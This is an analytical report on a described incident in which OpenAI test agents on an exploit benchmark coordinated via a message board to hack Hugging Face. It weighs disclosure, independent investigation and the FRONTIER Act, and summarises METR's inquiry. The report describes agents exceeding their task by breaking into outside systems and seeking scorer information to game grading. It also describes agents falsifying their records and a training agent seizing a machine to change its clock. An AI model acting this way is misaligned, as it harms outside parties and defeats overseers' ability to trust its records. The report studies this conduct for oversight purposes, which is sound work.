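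| Detection delay | The time from the first harm to its discovery | The dates, from which readers can calculate it | Mostly complete |
| Harm | Everyone affected, and what the agents took or changed | Much detail on Hugging Face and OpenAI, less on other services | Mostly complete |
| Earlier warnings | Who saw what, and why they decided as they did | The warnings, but few of the reasons | Partial |
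| Causes | Why the agents did it and why the company did not stop them | A good account of the training, little about the company's decisions | Partial |
| Fixes | What has changed, what has not yet, and by when it will | A long list with few dates | Partial |
| Remaining uncertainty | What the company could not establish | Scattered remarks | Partial |

Detection took more than a week. Agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on July 11, nearly eight days before the July 19 alert, and OpenAI needed another day to connect the two.

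OpenAI largely answered Stephen Casper's question about how the models' safeguards differed from the public ones. The agents lacked the hacking filters, the instructions that come with OpenAI's products, and the second model that reviews risky actions. Casper had also asked whether the models were "helpful-only", but OpenAI wrote only of "reduced cyber refusals" and "reduced safeguards". Some agents refused on ethical grounds to join the attack, so they evidently still had some limits from training, but readers can't tell how much OpenAI had removed.

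The most serious gap is that OpenAI did not disclose the instructions the agents had. Forlini explained that ExploitGym comes with standard templates, which a company can use unchanged or rewrite, and that OpenAI did not respond to a question about them. OpenAI's own experiment suggests that attacks on infrastructure could be far rarer with a public product's instructions and software than with the "lightweight, generic" instructions it uses to test research models. That makes the omission harder to defend, because readers need to see instructions that may have so much influence.

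OpenAI's account of the training is the strongest part of its explanation. In one training task, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular timestamp, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unusually broad permissions, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time, and was rewarded for doing so. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the research model.

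Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. Knowing this, other developers can check their own tests for impossible tasks and give agents a safe way to stop.

OpenAI explained its own conduct in much less detail. It wrote that the report focused on technical lessons and that it was reviewing its response processes separately. It explained a good deal about why the agents kept looking for a way out, but not who approved restarting the tests on July 7 or what that person knew. It also did not mention the two employees who had warned executives about weak monitoring.

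OpenAI's list of fixes is hard to assess because it mixes finished and unfinished work. Under the label "Changes made", OpenAI included tools it "is developing" and restrictions it was still putting in place. Outsiders could check progress later if OpenAI gave a date for each fix and a test that would show whether it works.

OpenAI should also have listed what it did not know. It disclosed in July that agents had entered two accounts on outside services without changing anything, but its August report does not describe what the agents read there. OpenAI also wrote that no attempt it observed to falsify an agent's record had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR and Redwood reported some small successes at falsifying transcripts. Both findings could be true if they concern different copies of the record, but OpenAI did not explain the apparent discrepancy.

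### Demands for more

Hugging Face asked for more detail a month before the full report. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI executives and on July 25 publicly called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for the industry to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defenses. OpenAI partly met the first request with its August documents.

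In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, House members complained that OpenAI had not yet released the relevant logs, and called for hearings and a full investigation into whether the company was at fault. Complete logs would let outsiders check OpenAI's account in detail, but they would also contain working attacks and Hugging Face's private data, so OpenAI could safely publish only an edited version.

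The August report prompted further questions, and Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's disaster management subcommittee, opened an investigation in a letter dated September 9. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reported that Hawley gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until October 1 to answer 16 questions and produce a wide range of documents. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that these include internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions. The documents could fill the largest gaps in OpenAI's account of its conduct.

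Hawley said OpenAI had "redacted many important details". The report does conceal the name of one company, which it calls "Organization 1", but most of its gaps are subjects OpenAI did not discuss, which readers are more likely to miss than a visible redaction. Hawley also called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behavior, the Deccan Chronicle reported. The strongest evidence for that charge is the July 7 restart. OpenAI published the relevant dates but not its reasons for restarting, which it would need to answer the criticism.

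Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, sent Altman a separate letter the same day. Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that the agents' campaign was "more sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had disclosed and that it included hijacking public websites to coordinate. If so, the August report left out some of what the agents did as well as some of what the company did. TechSpot reported that Blumenthal set a deadline of September 24 and asked about earlier containment failures and restrictions on independent investigators.

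An OpenAI spokesperson told Kapko that the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. This is true, but it doesn't address a complaint about what the report left out. A senator's letter cannot force a company to say more without a subpoena, and the public will see any reply only if the senator or the company releases it.

OpenAI could instead publish a dated supplement to its August report. The first version could cover the agents' instructions, the reasons for the July 7 restart and the outside accounts OpenAI has not yet explained. The company could add new findings as they emerge. Hugging Face, other developers and both senators could then work from the same document.

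## The case for and against independent investigation

A complete supplement to OpenAI's August report would still be OpenAI's account of its own failure. In an independent investigation, people who do not work for the company examine a particular failure. Several groups asked for one soon after OpenAI's first announcement. On July 29, Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) urged Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The next day, a coalition of AI safety and policy organizations asked the Trump administration to investigate with independent auditors, MeriTalk reported. MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, lists signatories from research groups such as FAR.AI and Palisade Research. In September, Arnold and Llerena called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams.

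### Four arguments for an outside investigator

A company can lose customers and lawsuits if an investigation concludes that its managers were careless. People tend to avoid or soften conclusions that would hurt them, so someone without that stake should draw the conclusions. OpenAI's August report fits this argument, because it explained the models' training well but gave no reasons for restarting the tests on July 7. However, cautious lawyers could also explain this omission, and Anthropic's second account of its own incidents was more critical of the company than its first. A company's stake in the outcome makes its findings less reliable but not worthless.

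Appointing outside investigators achieves little if the company still chooses the evidence. Investigators can assess only the records they see, so a company that selects those records can steer the result without pressuring them, and perhaps without meaning to. The investigators should therefore decide what to examine. The METR and Redwood researchers worked within limits that OpenAI had set. Other researchers later discovered nearly 20,000 posts, which Blumenthal cited in September as part of the evidence against OpenAI's account.

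One argument for independent investigation is that other developers run similar tests and can repeat the same mistakes, but a company has little commercial reason to teach its rivals, so someone with a duty to the whole industry should work out the lesson and publish it. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details of the attack. This argument supports publication more than independent investigation, since OpenAI's own announcement was enough to make Anthropic search its records. An outside investigator adds most when the lesson concerns bad management, because that is what a company has the least reason to publish.

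Finally, a company that has had no incidents looks the same from outside as one that has hidden them or never searched for them. Customers, insurers and lawmakers need to tell these companies apart, so someone needs the authority to look inside a company that has reported nothing. This is Freedman and Hadfield's core argument. They add that insurers struggle to cover catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted outside assessment of it. But the argument mainly supports audits. It supports investigations only indirectly, since people looking into one incident may come across others. Anthropic found its January break-in while it was collecting transcripts for METR.

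Freedman and Hadfield compare AI developers with Boeing, which could not decide alone that a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. The comparison is less reassuring because the FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees before two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. Freedman also has an interest in the debate as chief executive of Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers for AI.

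### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The NTSB is the best-known US body that investigates accidents without regulating the industry involved. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, so its investigators sometimes had to examine their own department. Congress made it fully independent in 1975. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its separation from the department was valuable after the 2025 collision near Washington, when the NTSB directed much of its criticism at the FAA.

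After a major crash, NTSB investigators take control of the wreckage and the flight recorders. They can inspect company records, question witnesses and issue subpoenas for documents or testimony. Most people who want answers from an AI company have no such power. When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, the company referred him to its conference talk, its blog post and other published material, according to a follow-up letter from his office.

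The NTSB can't employ an expert on every aircraft part, so it invites organizations to join an investigation as "parties". The airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union typically send technical staff, and the FAA takes part by law. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. According to slides published by the National Academies, parties share information with one another but leave public statements to the NTSB. The parties help establish the facts, which NTSB staff then analyze without them. The parties may submit their own analyses to the public record. Board members debate the draft report in public and vote on it, and those who disagree can write dissents.

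The final report states the "probable cause", which can include failures by managers and regulators as well as broken parts. It also makes recommendations, but the NTSB cannot write rules or make anyone follow its advice. The Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations to the department within 90 days and may refuse them. The lack of power to enforce recommendations limits what the NTSB can achieve, as the open recommendations from the Washington collision show. But because the NTSB does not write rules, it has none of its own to defend when it decides what went wrong.

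US law prevents people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in court, but they can still use its investigators' factual records. The law mainly keeps the board's judgment about the cause out of the lawsuit, which gives companies less reason to dispute the wording of the reports.

A board with similar powers could have demanded the instructions OpenAI gave its agents and questioned whoever approved the July 7 restart. OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog could all have supplied engineers, but the board alone would have decided how much the impossible tasks, the research model's training and the restart were each to blame.

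### RAND's criticism of the party system

The weakness of the party system is that the people with the most to lose help establish the facts. Salon (1999) reported that the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, had commissioned a study from the research organization RAND because of these potential conflicts of interest. Defenders of the system replied that every party has such a conflict. An airline, for example, has good reason to expose a manufacturer's mistake.

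The investigation of USAir Flight 427, which crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 and killed 132 people, shows how this can work. Boeing suspected the pilots' handling of the plane, while the pilots' union suspected the rudder. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely moved in the opposite direction from the pilots' command. Each side had tested the other's theory, but the investigation took four and a half years.

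*Safety in the Skies*, the RAND study (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), recommended changes to strengthen the party process. According to its abstract, the process works well under most circumstances, but conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to do so. The study also found that the NTSB lacked training, equipment and facilities, which left it more dependent on the parties. The Congressional Research Service (2006) still listed the NTSB's heavy reliance on interested experts as an issue Congress might examine, along with industry lobbying over the wording of findings. Some experts wanted the NTSB to work more closely with government laboratories and universities instead.

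An AI board would probably depend on the developer even more, because few outsiders know how a company trains its models. Its investigations might also involve fewer parties with opposing interests. Hugging Face had reason to challenge OpenAI's account, and Anthropic and Irregular could have challenged each other over the open internet connection. But if a model deceives its developer without involving anyone else's systems, the developer may be the only party.

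### The inquiry into Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board used part of the NTSB's approach to review computer security incidents. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members were government officials and private security experts. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

In 2023 the Cyber Safety Review Board examined an intrusion into Microsoft's email service by Storm-0558, a group US officials linked to China. The intruders had a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558*. The State Department noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft.

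In September 2023, Microsoft said publicly that the key had probably ended up in a "crash dump", a snapshot of a failed system's memory, and that the intruders had then taken it from the company's network. In November, Microsoft acknowledged to the board that this explanation was inaccurate, because it had found no crash dump containing the key. It did not correct the public version until March 12, 2024, about four months later, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

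The board's April 2024 report listed the delayed correction among the reasons for finding Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) reproduced the main conclusion, that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". The board also found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. A company investigating itself could not easily make that comparison, because its competitors would have little reason to share their records with it.

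Outside investigators can therefore learn more than a company tells the public, even without subpoenas. But neither the board nor Microsoft discovered how the intruders got the key, because evidence was missing. An independent AI board would face the same limit if a developer had deleted its transcripts.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft also does not look like an attack by hostile outsiders. Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* called it a well-earned rebuke and said the board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt. Joyce (2024), a board member, credited Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant efforts to improve its security since. Microsoft had announced its main security program in November 2023, during the inquiry, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the report caused.

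The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. They were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies at the time and had not published their findings. An executive order had created the board, so a new administration could stop its work without asking Congress.

### Objections and replies

Few people can interpret thousands of agent transcripts and also understand how a developer trains its models. Most of them work for the developers, which pay far more than a government board could. Freedman and Hadfield reply that much of the expertise already exists outside the developers, at organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio and at cybersecurity and audit firms. An investigation also needs specialists for only a few months. But audits, company-run tests and investigations would all draw on the same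 small group, and several serious incidents could occur at once in a month like July 2026. Even the NTSB has to ration its staff. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* found that NTSB officials considered factors such as media coverage and whether a celebrity was on board when deciding where to send investigators, though they said they gave priority to crashes likely to offer lessons for the whole industry.

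Companies also worry about trade secrets. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry opposition to the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. Investigators can examine secret material without publishing it, on the company's premises if copies would be too risky. These arrangements address most of the concern about access, though an investigator could still leave for a competitor. They help less when the secret material is also the cause of the incident. OpenAI traced some of its agents' behavior to particular training tasks. If it had insisted on keeping those tasks secret, a public report could have described the attack accurately without explaining it.

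Attackers could also learn from a detailed report. The usual reply is that investigators can wait for companies to fix the flaws and leave out working attack code, but they may not realize what a document gives away. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reported that the NTSB temporarily removed public documents from thousands of investigations in May 2026. It did so because people had used images it had published to reconstruct cockpit audio from a UPS plane that crashed in Louisville, Kentucky. Recent AI tools had made it easier to reconstruct audio from images that were safe to publish a few years earlier.

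An investigation might also slow down repairs. The engineers who understand the failure could spend days answering questions, and the company might hesitate to change a system that investigators want to examine. But a developer can copy the logs and the model and then fix the original, whereas air crash investigators have only one set of wreckage. Investigators can also make recommendations before they finish. The NTSB urged a ban on some helicopter flights near Washington six weeks after the 2025 collision, about ten months before it completed its investigation. Findings about the model in a final report could still be out of date after a year, though findings about how managers handled warnings would stay useful for longer.

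Investigations, like reporting duties, could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, and this objection is harder to answer. An investigator who arrives because of one break-in may find others in the company's records. Lawmakers could require companies to keep records and bar the use of investigation reports in damages suits, as the law does for NTSB reports. They could also let victims request an investigation, so that a company couldn't avoid one by not looking for incidents. But these measures would not protect companies from prosecutors. The State attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (August 4, 2026) told the company that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws and asked it to preserve its evidence. A company in that position will want its lawyers to review everything its engineers tell an investigator.

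An investigator can also become too close to the industry or to politicians. Former employees of AI companies would be natural recruits for a board, and some would hope to return to better-paid jobs in the industry. Fixed terms, limits on later employment and public votes would help. A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board was. But its members could still be removed early, as the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, was when the White House removed him in May 2025 before his term ended.

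These objections are better reasons to limit an independent investigation than to let the company investigate itself. The company has the same shortage of time, the same dangerous details to withhold, and a much larger conflict of interest. The main exception is the concern about discouraging searches, because a badly designed investigation system could leave everyone knowing less than before.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

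Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. They had started working on the bill before the announcement. It grew out of their draft Great American AI Act, which more than 200 state legislators opposed because it would have overridden state laws. King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the new bill, noted that critics of the draft considered the new bill a clear improvement. One of those critics, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

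The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) increase with a developer's size.

| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any size, with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
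| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

The bill calls the licensed verifiers independent verification organizations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them and could revoke their licenses.

A developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those involved in internal use of its models. It could impose confidentiality rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer couldn't edit it first. The report would have to describe any significant limits on the verifier's access. The developer would have to publish the report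 within 30 days, explaining any redactions, and officials who considered a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than those in the state laws. It includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover the Hugging Face attack. The closest the bill comes to an independent investigation is a special assessment by a licensed verifier, which the Under Secretary could order after such an incident.

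A special assessment could be badly biased if the company's regular verifier carries it out. That verifier may have approved the safeguards that failed. It could also lose its license if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. This rule gives verifiers a strong incentive to find weaknesses before an incident, but afterward it gives them an incentive to blame the company for ignoring their advice or to conclude that the safeguards were adequate.

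Each developer would also choose its own verifier. King expects companies to avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and expects the threat of losing a license to discourage lenient work. But a fast, cheap verifier isn't necessarily strict, and a developer might reasonably prefer one that rarely causes trouble. The bill would also make verifiers immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Few organizations would take the work without some immunity, but this much protection would leave the government to do nearly all the policing of bad verifiers.

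King identifies two further gaps. A company with little revenue could spend far more than $10 billion on research without owing the strictest duties. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so the law would not cover dangerous models if developers learned to train them with less computing power.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders could last up to 45 days and final orders up to 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. The summary also explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new frontier AI requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of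 the statutes this clause targets.

The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor from Virginia, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

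### Choosing an investigator

Evaluators invited by the company can start quickly and often know the models well. METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack within weeks, which a new government agency could hardly have done. But the company decides whether to invite anyone, and would be least likely to do so after its most embarrassing failures.

A government safety institute already has technical staff and some trust from developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a separate Obernolte bill to establish it in law. King points out that CAISI has no regulatory authority, but would like Congress to fund its technical work generously. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department and has paused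 its public reports, so it currently lacks the independence and openness an investigator needs. Institutes also have a conflict of interest because they run tests themselves. After the July incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, the institute was one of the organizations whose conduct needed investigating.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, favors private verifiers over a larger CAISI because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Competition among verifiers might well produce better tests, but that is a weaker reason to use private firms for investigations, which depend more on access to records and the power to question people.

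A permanent board would have the strongest claim to independence if Congress gave it subpoena power and kept it separate from the agency that licenses verifiers, but it would take the longest to set up. A state could act sooner, and many frontier developers are based in California, but a state would have trouble obtaining evidence held elsewhere and could come into conflict with federal law if the FRONTIER Act passed. Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* takes a more cautious approach by ordering a study of independent verification organizations, due by November 1, 2026. The study could also consider whether the state should license them.

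| Investigator | Who starts the inquiry | Access to evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators invited by the company | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | The company can refuse or narrow the inquiry |
| Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary, after an incident | Broad legal right to records, staff and systems | It may be judging safeguards it approved |
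| Existing safety institute | The institute, if the company cooperates | Mostly voluntary in the United States | Limited independence and no power to compel |
| State board | The board | Subpoenas, if state law provides them | Limited reach outside the state |
| Federal board | The board | Subpoenas, if Congress provides them | Slow to create and exposed to political pressure |

A small federal board seems the best choice to investigate the few most serious incidents each year, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. It could hire METR or a licensed verifier for technical work, as long as that organization had not approved the developer's safeguards. The developer and its regular verifier could still investigate routine failures.

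Congress could get part of this benefit by amending the FRONTIER Act's clause on special assessments instead of creating a board. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary would choose a verifier that had never worked for the developer, and the developer would pay a standard fee. The clause should also protect the developer's regular verifier from automatically losing its license if the verifier promptly hands over its records and admits what it missed.

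## Setting the terms of an independent investigation and carrying it out

Once a company agrees to let outsiders investigate, the two sides have to settle what the investigators may ask and which evidence they may see. METR published a framework for this on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on an inquiry that covered part of the framework.

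### METR's framework

METR wants investigators to establish what the models did and then why, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They would first ask which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards. They would also ask how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. To explain the behavior, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause.

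Complete transcripts can answer many questions about what happened, and interviews with staff help investigators understand how the company ran its tests and collected its records. But a transcript shows only one course of events, so METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves. They could restart an agent from the moment before it joined an attack, change one fact, and run each version many times. Suppose the agent joins the attack in 40 of 100 runs when its task is impossible, but in 4 of 100 when the task is possible. The investigators would then have good evidence that impossible tasks make attacks more likely.

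Investigators need access to the training data to answer questions about training. METR proposes using a model to search the data and count how often similar incidents occurred. This could show, for instance, whether the training task that rewarded an agent for taking control of a machine to change its clock was one of ten such cases or one of ten thousand.

For the most thorough investigations, METR recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. If a model trained without the suspect tasks doesn't break into systems, those tasks were probably a cause. These tests provide stronger evidence than the other methods, but they are expensive because they require training the model again. Repeating only the last stage of training would cost less but would miss causes in the earlier stages.

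METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was the narrower kind.

### The terms at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis. METR valued that use at about $400,000.

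OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. In practice, nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The investigators asked for the transcript of the agent that gained administrator access on June 26, and it showed the agent discovering a message board that other agents were already using. The agents had therefore begun cooperating before the period started.

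The two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigators to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. The first six resemble questions in METR's framework, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The investigation's terms left out three parts of the framework: whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior and what might correct it. The inquiry covered the agents' conduct in some depth, but its terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of the company's response.

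The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had put the model in restricted storage and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The company could have let the investigators run it under supervision on machines with no outside connection. If the stored copy still exists, someone could run it this way later.

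The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for each set of data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and described them as forthcoming. OpenAI also gave help that a contract might easily overlook. Its safety filters initially interfered with the analysis because the transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. It also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute.

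### How the evidence changed between visits

OpenAI had planned only one visit. The investigators' understanding of the attack changed so much over the next two visits that a report based only on the first would have been seriously incomplete.

| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; 150,000 entries from the message board, then all 1.2 million | Too little for confident conclusions |
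| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts, with approximate times for each action | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the investigators already had | Who wrote and read which messages, the order of events, and that some agents had falsified their records |

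(The 1.2 million entries amount to just over 70,000 messages and files, because agents split each file into many small pieces.)

OpenAI had found the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a reasonable way to find attackers, but it was less likely to find agents that saw the message board and stayed out of the attack, so it was a poor measure of how common attacking was. The later search covered any ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the main message board between July 7 and July 13, which let the investigators calculate a participation rate. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

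The broader set also corrected some simple misunderstandings. For example, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a large project. On the third visit they learned it was an agent's name.

The investigators obtained better evidence partly by describing what was wrong with the evidence they had. On August 3 they had sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but said they were willing to continue without it if their report could include an explanation of the gaps in the data. OpenAI chose to continue without it because collecting it would take substantial extra time. During the second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of those 15.

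A sample of 15 messages is tiny, and OpenAI later traced six of them with a more careful search. But when it searched for about 300 messages about the attack, it could trace only 25%, and it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the attack. OpenAI reported this on August 12 and invited the investigators back to examine a more complete set. Investigators should insist on the right to publish the limits of their evidence, because a company has a reason to remove those limits if it expects readers to see them.

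### What a sample of 100 messages can show

On the third visit, the investigators tested the larger set in the same way. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message or a program that sent it. One message remained unexplained.

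METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The best estimate from the sample of 100 messages is 99%. If the true share is *c*, the chance of tracing at least 99 of 100 messages is *c*^100 + 100*c*^99(1 − *c*). This falls to 2.5% when *c* is about 94.6%, which is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. "Well over 95%" is therefore likely but not certain, and it also depends on the six probable matches being right.

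The 93 exact matches indicate how much of the agents' activity the transcripts contain. Many transcripts were missing pieces because an agent's computing environment had reset or the record ended early. METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the activity. The sample alone is consistent with anything from about 86% to 97%, but a separate calculation put the loss from resets at 3% to 4%, which fits the estimate well.

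The sample can't rule out rare events. There were about 63,000 messages of this kind, so even 1% of them is about 630. If one in 1,000 concerned something especially serious, a sample of 100 would contain none of these about 90% of the time. The check also started from the main message board, so it could not measure what agents did elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorized communication through Artifactory, but the investigators did not examine that figure carefully. The investigators also found agents exchanging files through outside services.

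### How the agents worked together

The main message board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget of computing time. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second began assigning work to others. While the second agent was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

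The agents also invented rules for working together. They named owners for shared files, asked one another to hold off on risky actions and gave others a chance to veto plans. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a significant step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who had sent a message, but at least one agent trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

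Many readers were most surprised by how much agents risked for the group. Some tried experiments that could ruin their own chance of completing their tasks, because the results might help others. A coordinating agent had recruiters look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent agreed, tried to delay, came under pressure to keep its promise and finally reasoned, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice." The investigators added this case after they had left OpenAI's offices and could no longer check whether the agent went through with it.

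METR believes the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. That seems right for experiments in which one agent had to fail so that others could learn from the result. It is less clear for the rest of the work, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer and may have wasted much of their effort.

One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. This could explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers, but the topic was outside the seven questions and the investigators could not pursue it.

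### What the agents wanted

The finding that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for information about the scorer is based on 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, a smaller group than readers might assume from the headline numbers. The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of those 100 and label each one with one or more reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
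| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 agents were labelled as acting primarily because of the scorer, and roughly 30 because of solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they warned that the two reasons are hard to separate, because an agent might read another agent's attempt either to find an answer or to learn how the scorer had treated it. OpenAI's original explanation, that the agents wanted solutions, therefore had some basis but was incomplete.

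The agents generally understood that the attack lay outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." Ethical objections occasionally had an effect. When one agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (an attempt to manipulate a person). The agent that vetoed it had found the Hugging Face credentials that made the attack possible.

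A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job or that they had no one to tell. None looked for a way to report the problem. Developers could easily give test agents a reporting channel, and it would be useful to learn whether the agents would use it.

The inquiry also answered some questions about the models and their instructions that OpenAI's August documents had left open. METR, which described the instructions but did not reproduce them, said agents were told to use one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. This makes it harder to argue that the agents simply misunderstood their task. Stephen Casper had raised the possibility of a "helpful-only" model in July. The investigators understood that neither model was "helpful-only", but they could not test this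 themselves for the research model, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used that model.

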